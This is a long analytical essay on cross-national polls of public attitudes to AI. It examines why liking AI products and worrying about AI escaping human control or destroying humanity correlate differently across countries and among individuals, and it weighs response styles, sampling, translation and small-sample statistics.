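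Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. If people who are undecided about AI are also less likely to call an escaped AI system a real threat, this could help explain why concern is lower in continental Europe. The published results don't test this, because they cover harm to society and not extinction or loss of control.

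Hofstede's culture scores don't explain the split between the two groups. Continental countries average 74 on uncertainty avoidance and English-speaking ones 44, so we would expect continental Europeans to worry more, but they worry less. Across the fifteen Western countries in the Ipsos survey, people in more individualist countries worry more, with a correlation of +0.64, but worldwide, individualism goes with less worry. If individualism did affect worry, we would need separate explanations for why it raised worry in the West and lowered it elsewhere.

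The Western link also depends on Hofstede's old scores, which put the United States, Australia and Britain at the top. Newer measures of individualism tend to place Sweden and the Netherlands above the United States, which would weaken or even reverse the link.

These predictors can explain little within the West, as a comparison of Ireland and Sweden shows. Both countries are rich, and they score 9.2 and 9.4 for democracy, 70 and 71 for individualism, and 35 and 29 for uncertainty avoidance. In each, 43% of people are confident that their government could respond to an escaped AI defence system. Yet 62% of the Irish call that threat real, compared with 51% of Swedes, and the gap was slightly larger in 2024. One difference is that the Irish, like Britons and Americans, speak English as a first language, and much of the world's news about AI appears in English.

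## How much of the pattern comes from how people answer surveys?

Some of the differences between countries may come from the surveys rather than from people's opinions. A habit of agreeing with statements probably exaggerates how much more Southeast Asians like AI products than Westerners do. It explains much less of their greater worry about losing control of AI. The more serious problem is that pollsters reach different kinds of people in rich and poor countries, which could account for a good part of the gap in worry.

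### A habit of agreeing

The best-studied response style is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster offers. Someone with this habit might agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks and also that they make her nervous. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness are now nearly equal worldwide, and that the same people often feel both. Many of them surely have mixed feelings, but a habit of agreeing would produce the same result.

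Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, differs between countries and is fairly stable. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work in which national estimates of acquiescence from different surveys correlated at 0.5 to 0.7, even though the surveys used different questions and respondents.

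Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and extremity in cross-national surveys*, found more acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, in poorer and less individualist countries. People in those countries also tend to be more comfortable with AI products and more worried about losing control of AI. If they agree more readily with any statement, part of the link between these attitudes and national income and individualism may have nothing to do with AI.

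The evidence on uncertainty avoidance is mixed. Van Dijk and colleagues found more acquiescence where it is high, as did a 26-country study described in Harzing's *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017). A ten-country study that Smith and colleagues summarise found less.

Acquiescence depends on the form of the question, so researchers can't simply measure it in one questionnaire and subtract it from a country's results in another. Smith and colleagues studied 55 cultural groups in 33 nations and found that, on an ordinary agree–disagree scale, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that favour harmony and similarity with others. When people instead rated how similar they were to someone in a short description, it was strongest in cultures that favour self-reliance.

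Of the two Ipsos questions compared earlier, the one about the benefits of AI products asks people to agree or disagree, while the one about an escaped AI defence system asks how real the threat is. A habit of agreeing should therefore raise reported comfort with AI more than reported concern.

Bricker's 2025 report allows a rough estimate of how much of the pattern comes from how people answer surveys. It includes two agree–disagree statements, one that the world became more dangerous over the past year and another that more things are getting better than worse. Optimism should lower agreement with the first and raise agreement with the second, while a habit of agreeing should raise both.

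In the ten countries most comfortable with AI products, an average of 50% agree that more things are getting better, compared with 27% in the eleven least comfortable countries. Agreement that the world became more dangerous is only three points lower in the comfortable countries (78% compared with 81%). If optimism explained the whole 23-point gap on the first question, agreement on the second should be far lower there. Both results would fit if a habit of agreeing added 10 points to each answer in the comfortable countries, while extra optimism added 13 points to the first and took 13 from the second (10 + 13 = 23 and 10 − 13 = −3).

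On this estimate, the habit could account for about 10 of the 27 points that separate the two groups on comfort with AI products. The rest would still be a large difference. (The calculation uses Bricker's country figures and assumes that optimism moves the two statements by equal amounts, which may not be true.)

### Extreme answers and translation

Some survey respondents tend to choose the ends of a rating scale, while others avoid them. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of managers in 38 nations in which extreme answers were more common in individualist cultures. Van Dijk and colleagues found no such link. They found only that extreme answers were more common in countries with lower well-being or higher uncertainty avoidance.

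This habit probably matters little for the question about the escaped defence system. Ipsos adds the "very real" and "somewhat real" answers together, so someone who avoids the word "very" still counts as concerned. The habit could matter more in Politico's poll on the destruction of humanity, where Americans stood out mainly for choosing "almost certain", as we would expect if they were simply more willing to choose the strongest answer.

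Translation can also shift results. In the International Social Survey Programme, a long-running survey in more than 40 countries, the second answer on a five-point scale means "agree" in some languages and "somewhat agree" in others. Someone who mildly agrees with a statement may choose "somewhat agree" but not "agree". The phrase "breaking free of human control" could also suggest a software fault in one language and a robot uprising in another.

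Countries that share a language offer a partial check, because translation can't explain the gaps between them. Colombians and Spaniards presumably read much the same Spanish, but 70% of Colombians call an escaped defence system a real threat, compared with 56% of Spaniards. Belgians, who mostly speak Dutch or French, are more worried (62%) than either the Dutch (58%) or the French (56%).

Differences in question wording between languages could still contribute to the split between English-speaking countries and continental Europe. The figures for Britain, Ireland, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States all lie between 58% and 64%, and a shared English wording would tend to keep them close together.

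### Do people in some countries call every danger real?

Indonesians might call an escaped AI system a real threat because they call most dangers real. The 2025 security survey can test this, since it asked about ten threats on the same scale. Some of them, such as natural disasters, depend on where people live. Three depend less on local conditions: hacking, disinformation, and a nuclear, biological or chemical attack somewhere in the world. Their average gives a rough measure of each country's general threat level. (The averages and correlations here are calculations from Bricker's tables.)

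Six countries have a general threat level between 80% and 82%.

| Country | Hacking | Disinformation | Nuclear, biological or chemical attack | Average of the three | AI escaping control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 83 | 84 | 74 | 80 | 51 |
| Netherlands | 83 | 86 | 71 | 80 | 58 |
| United States | 82 | 82 | 76 | 80 | 64 |
| Singapore | 84 | 77 | 84 | 82 | 71 |
| South Africa | 83 | 79 | 82 | 81 | 72 |
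| Indonesia | 85 | 85 | 75 | 82 | 79 |

Swedes' and Indonesians' answers differ by at most two points on each of the three ordinary threats, but by 28 points on AI. How highly they rate threats in general therefore doesn't explain the AI gap.

Across all 30 countries, the general threat level has a correlation of +0.44 with concern about AI and accounts for about a fifth of the variation in it. A country ten points higher on the other threats is about five points higher on AI.

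However, a general readiness to see threats explains none of the link between liking AI products and worrying about losing control. The general threat level averages 75.8% in the ten countries most comfortable with AI products and 76.3% in the eleven least comfortable. Concern about AI is eight points higher in the first group, even though people there are no more inclined to call the other three dangers real. Nor does this readiness explain the eight-point income gap in concern about AI, since the general threat level is 75% in middle-income countries and 76% in high-income ones.

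Americans fit the theory better. They are more worried about an escaped system than their coolness towards AI products would suggest, but their 64% is exactly what their general threat level predicts. The five English-speaking countries compared earlier also have a general threat level about four points higher than the nine continental European ones, which would account for roughly a third of their seven-point lead in worry about AI.

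A weakness of this test is that two countries can reach the same average for different reasons. In the same survey, 69% of Swedes named Russia as the greatest security threat to their country, so they have good reason to worry about hacking and disinformation. Indonesians might reach the same average only because they agree more readily with survey statements.

A uniform habit of calling dangers real can't explain the whole gap between Indonesia, where 79% call the AI threat real, and Sweden, where 51% do. Suppose that a fixed share of Indonesians who don't consider a danger real say that it is. If Indonesia's true figure for AI were also 51%, that share would have to be 57%, because 51 + 0.57 × 49 = 79. At least 57% of Indonesians would then call any danger real, even one that nobody there believed in. But only 54% call the threat of their country entering an armed conflict real, and only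 43% agree that AI products make them nervous. People may still guess "somewhat real" more often when they know little about a danger, and an escaped AI system is less familiar than a war.

The latest Ipsos results are also evidence against a general rise in fear. Between 2025 and 2026, concern about an escaped AI system rose by four points, while concern about disinformation stayed at 77% and concern about hacking fell from 77% to 76%.

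### India's sudden calm

Between 2024 and 2025, Indian concern fell on all ten threats, by 9 to 16 points. Concern about an escaped AI system fell by 15 points, while concern about the other nine threats fell by about 13 points on average, so at most a couple of points of the AI decline were specific to AI.

The year before, the figures had moved together in the other direction. *Citizens of 30 Countries Assess Threats and Engagement in International Affairs* (Bricker, 2024) shows Indian concern rising by 8 to 10 points on every threat that Ipsos had also asked about in 2023, from AI to epidemics. It is hard to think of an event that would raise fear of epidemics, hackers and runaway weapons by almost the same amount.

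The 2025 drop is even stranger given that year's events. In April, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and in May, India and Pakistan fought for four days. Between the autumns of 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who saw a real threat of armed conflict fell by 14 percentage points, and the share who saw a real threat of terrorism fell by nine.

Ipsos' *Worry About Possible World War III Drops as Regional Conflicts Rage On* (2024) names the same Indian survey platform, IndiaBus, that the company used in 2025, so a switch of platform doesn't explain the drop in fear. A general decline in positive answers doesn't explain it either, because Indians' confidence that the government could respond rose for all ten threats, by one to nine points. Patriotism after the fighting, a change in whom interviewers reached, or a change in how freely people spoke might explain why fear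 fell while confidence rose.

Whatever the cause, India's figure for AI is low mostly because its figures for all threats are low. Its general threat level was 59% in 2025, by far the lowest of the 30 countries. Its figure for AI was only two points lower, compared with a difference of 14 points in the average country. Indians' answers on the other threats would predict about 53% for AI, so the actual 57% is slightly high. On this measure, India fits the pattern in which countries keen on AI products worry more about losing control, though it had looked like the main exception.

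The fall is also poor evidence that nervousness about AI products and concern about catastrophic AI risk can move in opposite directions, even though nervousness rose in India over roughly the same period.

### Who is in the sample

Ipsos describes its samples in 17 countries as representative of adults under 75. India's sample is urban, and the twelve samples that are more urban, educated or affluent than the population come mostly from poorer countries.

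Concern about an escaped AI system averages 68% in the countries with these "connected" samples and 58% in the countries with representative ones. The ten-point gap is larger than the one between middle-income and high-income countries. It is also mostly specific to AI, since the general threat level differs by only two points (77% compared with 75%). The kind of person in the sample therefore predicts concern about AI at least as well as national income does. (This comparison is calculated from Bricker's figures and Ipsos' description of its samples.)

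Income and sample type are hard to separate because they overlap almost completely. Argentina is the only middle-income country with a representative sample, and its concern is 58%, the same as the average for rich countries with such samples. Chile, Ireland and Singapore are rich countries with connected samples, and their average is 65%. These four cases suggest that sampling matters more than income. But nearly everyone in Ireland and Singapore is online, so an online poll should miss few people there. The average for Chile and Ireland without Singapore is also lower, at 62%.

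Sampling could explain the whole gap only if people outside the samples had very different views. Suppose that 60% of a country's adults resemble those whom Ipsos interviews, and that 68% of that group call the threat real. The national figure would then be 58% only if 43% of everyone else agreed, 25 points fewer. That difference is large but possible, since a farmer who has never heard of AI has little reason to fear that it will escape. A smaller difference would still explain part of the gap.

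Indonesia's result is harder to explain this way. With the same 60% share, the unreached Indonesians would have to score about 9% to bring the country down to Sweden's level. So better samples could weaken the general pattern considerably without removing the contrast between Indonesia and Sweden.

### China, wording and political caution

In the 2023 edition of Ipsos Predictions, people in China were among the most likely to expect trouble from a rogue AI program. But China had the second-lowest level of fear in Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the United States had the second-highest. Morning Consult asked about 1,000 adults in each of 19 countries whether AI was a major threat, a minor threat or not a threat to their country. It then averaged the answers for each country, leaving out people with no opinion.

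Part of China's change in position may be real. Between the two polls, chatbots spread through daily life and Chinese companies released models that rivalled American ones. But the questions are also about different things. A rogue program can cause problems "around the world" without doing much harm to China. Someone in Shanghai may expect AI to make China richer and still think a badly built system will cause an accident somewhere.

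The rest of Morning Consult's ranking also differs from the Ipsos security survey's. People in developed countries generally saw AI as more of a threat than people in developing ones. The exceptions included South Africa, which ranked near the top, and Japan and South Korea, which ranked fairly low. Morning Consult suggests that white-collar workers in rich countries fear for their jobs.

This is further evidence that people in poorer countries don't simply call everything a threat, because they would then have scored high here too. It also suggests that "a threat to your country" makes people think of AI's everyday effects, so they answer much as they do when asked about AI products. A pollster could find people in rich countries either more or less worried about AI than people in poor ones, depending on whether the question mentions the country or human control.

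Political caution could also have affected the Chinese results. AI is a national priority in China, so calling it a threat to the country might sound like criticism of the government, while expressing concern about a rogue program somewhere in the world would not. Morning Consult warns that its wording may draw more confident or positive answers from Chinese respondents. In *Munich Security Index 2024*, Bunde, Eisentraut and colleagues (2024) warn more broadly that people in autocracies may not feel able to speak freely, and advise particular caution with results from China.

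But a low figure isn't proof of fear, because many Chinese people use AI enthusiastically and honest enthusiasm would lower the figure too. Morning Consult found that older and rural people were warier of AI in both China and the United States. If Chinese respondents had merely repeated an approved opinion, we would expect their answers to vary less by age and place, though young city dwellers could conceivably be more careful about what they say.

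Researchers can use a list experiment to distinguish what people believe from what they are willing to say. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "AI could escape human control in this country". If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has had to say so directly. Comparing that 40% with the share who agree when asked directly would show how much people hold back.

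For now, there is little data to apply the method to. The Politico poll, YouGov's poll on causes of extinction and the Ipsos security survey all leave out China, and Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in China only about the risk of AI in general. In these international polls, the rogue program question remains the closest measure of Chinese concern about loss of control.

Reluctance to criticise could also affect answers in other countries, and it would probably distort confidence in government more than fear of AI. In Singapore, 61% say they are confident that the government could deal with an escaped AI system, but some of them may say so out of politeness. If they were also reluctant to admit that a government weapon might escape, true concern in Singapore would be higher than the reported 71%.

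### How little 30 countries can prove

Even perfect answers from perfect samples would leave a problem of numbers. Two unrelated lists of 30 countries will almost never have a correlation of exactly zero. The usual test asks how strong a correlation has to be before chance alone would produce one that strong, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. The threshold depends on the number of countries, *n*:

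*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *n* − 2)

Here *t* comes from a standard statistical table. It is 2.05 for 30 countries and 2.78 for six, which gives the thresholds of 0.36 and 0.81 used earlier.

| Number of countries | Weakest significant correlation | True correlation needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 | about 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.51 | about 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.36 | about 0.49 |
| 85 | 0.21 | about 0.30 |

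As the last column shows, if the true correlation between individualism and concern were 0.3, a study of 30 countries would have only about a 36% chance of finding a significant result. It would take about 85 countries to raise that chance to 80%, and none of the polls on loss of control covers nearly that many.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With six countries, a correlation must be at least 0.81 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, every significant result in the right direction would be at least 2.7 times the true value.

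Significant correlations are imprecise too. The correlation of −0.58 between high national income and concern has a 95% interval of about −0.28 to −0.78, so income might account for anywhere from 8% to 61% of the variation in concern between countries. The correlation of +0.68 between comfort and concern has an interval of about 0.42 to 0.84, so the link is positive but its strength is quite uncertain.

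These calculations overstate the evidence because they treat each country as independent. Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand, for example, share a language and much of their news and history. If the 30 countries provided only as much evidence as 15 independent ones, the threshold would rise to 0.51. Income (−0.58) and democracy (−0.57) would still pass, individualism (−0.53) would barely pass, and the general threat level (+0.44) would fail.

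Testing many predictors raises the risk of a false positive. If five independent predictors have no real link to concern, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95⁵). The predictors here overlap, which lowers that chance somewhat, but running the analysis with and without the Southeast Asian countries adds more tests.

Even a million interviews in each of the 30 countries would barely change the thresholds, because only about a tenth of the variation in concern between countries comes from sampling error. Adding interviews or countries also wouldn't reduce a bias that affects all the poorer countries in the same way, such as samples drawn from the more connected part of the population.

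## Does comfort go with less catastrophic worry among individuals?

Individuals who are more comfortable with AI tend to worry less about catastrophe, though the link is modest. In Germany, China and Britain, people who trust AI are less likely than others to believe that it will destroy humankind. The pattern is reversed across countries, where liking AI products goes with more worry about losing control of AI.

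Studies of individuals can have much larger samples than comparisons of countries, such as 400 people instead of 30 countries. But many of the participants are students or online volunteers, and few researchers have asked the same people about both their comfort with AI and their worry about catastrophe.

### Trusting AI and expecting it to destroy humankind

The Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence scale, a questionnaire from 2021, covers both comfort with AI and catastrophic worry. People rate five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree). Two statements measure acceptance (that they trust AI, and that it will benefit humankind), and three measure fear (that they fear AI, that it will destroy humankind, and that it will cause many job losses). In *Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence*, Sindermann, Sha and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 461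 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 native English speakers in London. More than four in five participants in each country were students.

The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of statements that each person tends to answer similarly. The acceptance statements formed one group and the fear statements another. A statement's loading shows how closely it is related to its group, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

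| | Germany | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading: I trust AI | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Loading: I fear AI | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Loading: AI will destroy humankind | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Loading: AI will cause many job losses | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Estimated correlation between trusting AI and expecting it to destroy humankind | −0.24 | −0.35 | −0.34 |

People who expect AI to destroy humankind also tend to say they fear it. Expecting job losses is much less closely related to the other fear statements, especially in China. Many of the Chinese participants attended a technology-oriented university, and Sindermann and colleagues suggest that they are learning to build AI and work alongside it. In another survey of 82 people at that university, the extinction statement had the highest loading of any statement, at 0.90.

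The bottom row of the table is a rough estimate from the published figures, not a reported result. The researchers found that acceptance and fear were negatively correlated in all three countries. The stronger this correlation is, the more of the variation in all five answers a single component explains, and the paper reports how much it explains. Working backwards from that amount gives a correlation between acceptance and fear of about −0.55 in Germany and −0.65 in China and Britain. Multiplying this by the loadings of two statements gives the correlation between them, for example −0.55 × 0.69 × 0.64 = −0.24 in Germany. The estimate is least reliable for China, where the two-group model fitted people's answers poorly.

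Because all five statements use an agree–disagree scale, a habit of agreeing probably makes these correlations look weaker than they are.

Fear has an even weaker link with willingness to use particular products. The German and Chinese participants rated how willing they were to use self-driving cars, the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, and two humanoid robots. Willingness correlated with acceptance of AI at 0.31 to 0.47, depending on the product and country, and with fear at −0.10 to −0.25. Even the strongest correlation with fear accounts for only about 6% of the variation in willingness. Many people who are afraid of AI would therefore still use Siri.

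Later work supports treating acceptance and fear as two separate attitudes. *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* surveyed 1,048 people using the German questionnaire with a five-point scale. Answers to the fear statements were more consistent with each other than in the original German sample, with a reliability of 0.77 rather than 0.66 (the maximum is 1). *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale* adapted similar questions to chatbots and found that they formed the same two groups, acceptance and fear, when 576 Chinese users answered them.

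### How Germans and Chinese weigh possible futures

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) studied views of 71 things that AI might do within ten years, from writing news to destroying humanity. The researchers recruited 52 people in Germany and 60 in China through friends, colleagues and relatives. Each participant rated 15 of the 71, chosen at random, on how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

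Participants who saw more risk in these futures also saw less benefit. The correlation was −0.50 in the Chinese sample and −0.34 in the German one, though the German result fell just short of statistical significance. Researchers often find this pattern with other technologies. Nearly all the statements are about ordinary uses and social effects of AI, so these correlations mostly describe everyday attitudes.

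The Chinese participants were more positive overall, even though risk weighed more heavily in their ratings than in the Germans'. Brauner and colleagues used regression to relate each future's overall rating to its risk and benefit. Benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the Germans (coefficients of 0.72 and −0.34), while the Chinese gave the two almost equal weight (0.48 and −0.46). The Chinese also rated a future with neutral risk and benefit slightly positively, while the Germans rated it slightly negatively, so something besides risk and benefit made the Chinese keener on AI.

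Three of the statements come close to catastrophic concern.

| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood, China | Likelihood, Germany | Risk, China | Risk, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −37 | 0 | +7 | +70 |
| considers humans a threat | −23 | −41 | +6 | +41 |
| destroys humanity | −19 | −54 | +14 | −21 |

The Germans thought loss of control was more likely than the Chinese did, and much riskier. But they thought AI was less likely to destroy humanity than the Chinese did. They also rated the destruction of humanity as less of a personal risk than AI making hiring decisions (−21 compared with +39), which makes little sense if they imagined humanity really being destroyed. Some may have answered the question about risk as if it were about likelihood.

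The samples are too small to support conclusions about single statements. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 11 German and 13 Chinese participants rated each one. If one German participant moved from one end of the scale to the other, the German average for a statement would change by about 18 points.

Comparisons of average fear between Germany and China are inconsistent too. In the 2021 study, the Chinese sample had the highest acceptance and the lowest fear of the three, as expected if fear were the opposite of comfort. But Sindermann and colleagues found signs that people with the same attitude might score differently in different countries, and advise caution in comparing the averages. In a later German–Chinese comparison that Brauner and colleagues describe, the Chinese participants again accepted AI more but did not fear it less.

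Chinese people don't seem to consider human extinction less likely than Americans do, either. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people for the chance of extinction this century from any cause. The median estimate was 5% among 185 Americans and 15% among 143 Chinese participants, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected lower Chinese estimates, partly because people in collectivist societies may worry less about technological risks. The question doesn't isolate AI, so someone who gave a high figure may have been thinking of nuclear war.

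### Nervous and excited at the same time

Even with a correlation of −0.3 between trusting AI and fearing catastrophe, many people would have both attitudes. If both attitudes followed bell curves, about 40% of the more trusting half of the population would also be in the more fearful half, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

An age group can also score high on two apparently opposite feelings. In Ipsos' 2026 AI Monitor, people under 35 were both the most nervous about AI (52%) and the most excited (56%). At least 8% must have felt both, and the overlap is probably much larger. Young people use AI more and have longer careers ahead of them, so they may have more to gain and more to lose. But these feelings are about everyday AI, and the results don't show whether nervous young people also fear a catastrophe.

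*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association with Community* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) grouped 5,255 American adults by their patterns of worry about AI, using a Pew survey from August 2024. The survey covered six risks: bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, job losses and reduced human connection. It had no question about extinction. People in the largest group, 43% of the sample, were typically "very concerned" about each of the six. Yet only 54% of this group were more concerned than excited about AI in general. The rest were more excited or felt both equally.

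Another 29% of Americans were in a group that Rafe and colleagues call "Extreme Alarm". Groups that worried more about AI also tended to see speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as bigger problems where they lived. Some people may therefore be more likely than others to call any danger serious, just as the general threat level differs between countries. They would then report more worry about AI catastrophe whether or not they liked AI products.

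### Who worries about catastrophe within a country?

Sex, age, education and income all help predict people's comfort with everyday AI, but they are poor predictors of who fears superintelligence. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes a survey of 403 Americans conducted for the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems, including misinformation, job losses, AI relationships and a superintelligence that gains the power to shape civilisation, possibly in harmful ways.

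Superintelligence came 13th of the 16, well behind misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Spirituality was the only personal trait in the survey that had a statistically significant correlation stronger than 0.15 with worry about superintelligence. That correlation was 0.20, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation. Women were more worried than men about AI weapons (a correlation of 0.17) but not noticeably more about superintelligence. The Ipsos question about an escaped defence system combines the two, so it might show a difference between the sexes that a question about superintelligence alone would not.

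Overall concern in the same survey can be measured as the average of all 16 ratings. Among these Americans, women and spiritual people were slightly more concerned. Age, education, social class, politics and knowledge of AI made no significant difference. Neither did household income, although income does predict worry between countries. All the traits together explained only 8% of the variation in overall concern.

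Politics may matter more than this survey suggests, since a sample of 403 could easily miss a gap like the ten points between Harris and Trump voters in the Politico poll. The sample also included only ten self-described AI experts, too few to show whether experts worry more or less than everyone else.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI from causing harm, were the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study them. Knowing how to use a chatbot is a different kind of knowledge, and we have no reason to expect it to have the same effect.

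People who use AI often may worry less about losing control to it, but the evidence is indirect. In the data behind *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), about 11% of people who named loss of human agency as a risk used generative AI frequently, compared with 26% of people who were optimistic about AI's effect on society and about 14% of the whole sample (calculated from the results for each age group). Loss of human agency could mean anything from letting an app choose one's music to losing control of civilisation. Age could also explain part of the gap, since 30% of people aged 25–34 used generative AI frequently, but fewer than 2% of those over 75 did.

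Men usually use AI more than women, but among people who named loss of human agency, almost equal shares used it frequently (11.0% of men and 10.5% of women). Among those who named risks to mental health, 24% of men and 12% of women used AI frequently. The relationship between worry and everyday use may therefore depend on the risk, which a single score for "concern about AI" would hide.

### Do stories about extinction displace other worries?

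Critics of warnings about extinction sometimes argue that these warnings distract the public from harms AI is already causing. If people had a fixed amount of worry to divide between the two, catastrophic concern would rise as everyday concern fell. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the critics' claim in three online experiments in 2024. They had 10,800 participants in total, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American.

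The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening lines about AI threatening humanity's existence, another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

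Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the best evidence that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests, and the effect disappeared in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

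A factor analysis also separated catastrophic risks from present harms. This fits the results from the five-statement questionnaire, where worry about job losses was only weakly correlated with the other fears. In the Clearer Thinking survey, by contrast, one factor accounted for about half the variation across all 16 worries. These findings are compatible because two distinct groups of worries can still be correlated. Someone who is very worried about deepfakes is probably more worried than average about superintelligence, but we can't predict the second worry from the first with much confidence.

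A few headlines can change people's answers by about a quarter of a point, so news coverage could produce some of the differences between countries if people in some places read many more such stories. The experiments measured answers soon after reading, so they don't show whether the effect lasts. In the Clearer Thinking survey, a random half of the participants read longer descriptions of all 16 problems. Their average concern was only 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not a statistically significant difference, but the survey may have been too small to detect an effect like the one in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

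### Why the individual link doesn't cancel the country link

People who are more comfortable with AI probably tend to worry less about catastrophe, but across countries in the 2025 Ipsos surveys, the link between comfort and catastrophic worry is clearly positive (+0.68). The one-scale theory is therefore partly right for individuals but not for countries.

Both links can hold at once, as in the invented example of three countries, and the individual link would dominate in a pooled sample. Judging by the spread of the national averages, the country a person lives in accounts for only about 6% of the variation between individuals in comfort and 2% in concern. Suppose the correlation between individuals is −0.2 within every country. If Ipsos had asked the same people both questions and pooled them all, the correlation would be

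0.68 × √(0.06 × 0.02) − 0.2 × √(0.94 × 0.98) ≈ −0.17.

The country pattern would change the pooled result by only about 0.02, although it is the stronger of the two correlations. (The calculation is an illustration that uses the published national averages.)

If the signs differ, that is further evidence that enthusiasm for AI products isn't what makes Southeast Asians worry about losing control of AI. Worry also won't necessarily fall in a country as its people become more comfortable with AI. An individual who comes to trust AI might worry less, but a war or a frightening news story could raise everyone's worry.

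The main gap in this evidence is that the individual studies come from Germany, China, Britain and the United States, while the positive country link depends heavily on Southeast Asia. In Indonesia, given the figures for comfort (85%) and concern (79%), the correlation between the two among individuals could be anywhere from −0.22 to +0.81. If it is strongly positive, Indonesian enthusiasts are more worried than Indonesian sceptics, and the individual link there has the same sign as the country link.

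## Why might comfort and catastrophic worry diverge between countries?

Southeast Asians tend to like AI products and to worry about losing control of AI, while Swedes are less inclined to do either. Unusual samples and habits in answering surveys may explain part of that difference, but probably not all of it. The rest could come from people's beliefs about how powerful AI is, whether they trust anyone to deal with an accident, which warnings they have heard, or what they personally stand to gain. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they make different predictions.

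### Belief in AI's power

People who believe AI is highly capable have reason to expect both large benefits and large dangers from it. If people in some countries rate AI's abilities more highly, because of the AI they have used or what their governments promise, those countries will score higher on both comfort and concern.

Among pollsters, Ipsos comes closest to this view, having found that the same people are often both excited and nervous about AI. American polls from September 2026 show a similar mixture. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports both, and CBS News found optimism about AI's scientific advances alongside worry about models acting on their own. Howell's regressions offer some support across countries, since people in poorer and less educated countries were more likely to expect AI to change things.

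This explanation needs refining, though, because Ipsos measures comfort by asking whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Suppose *p* is how powerful someone thinks AI is, and each unit of power brings *b* units of good and *h* units of harm. The net benefit is then *p*(*b* − *h*), which rises with *p* only if *b* is larger than *h*. Thinking AI is more powerful will therefore make people more comfortable with it if they expect more good than harm, but less comfortable and more afraid if they expect more harm than good. Comfort and concern should then rise together in enthusiastic countries and move in opposite directions in sceptical ones.

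The 2025 Ipsos figures fit about half of this prediction. Among the ten countries most comfortable with AI products, the correlation between comfort and concern is +0.67. Among the eleven least comfortable it is almost exactly zero, when the refined explanation predicts a negative number. Neither result is very solid. Leaving out Indonesia lowers the first correlation to +0.37, and the eleven sceptical countries have such similar comfort scores (40% to 48%) that a real link among them would be hard to see. (These correlations are calculated from the published country figures.)

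It seems that Americans think AI is powerful and don't much like that. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that half of Americans see AI as a critical threat to the country's vital interests over the next decade.

The formula also helps explain why individuals who are more comfortable with AI tend to worry less about it. People in the same country may roughly agree on how powerful AI is but disagree about whether it will do good. In that case, the people who like AI will mostly be those who expect little harm from it, so comfort and worry will be negatively correlated within the country.

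Some evidence counts against the whole idea, however. A person who thinks AI is very powerful should also be afraid of what people could do with it. In Bricker's 2023 survey, an average of 70% of people in the ten countries keenest on AI products were worried about autonomous weapons that use AI, compared with 68% in the eleven least keen countries. For AI-powered hacking tools, the averages were 75% and 73%. Both gaps are two points, compared with eight points for an escaped defence system in 2025.

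Including India, where worry about both was lowest, narrows these gaps. Without India, they are about four points, and the gap for an escaped system is about nine. The comparison is also imperfect because it sets answers about being "worried" against answers about a "real" threat, and 2023 answers against 2025 comfort scores. Still, a general belief in AI's power should come with more fear of AI weapons, and it hardly does.

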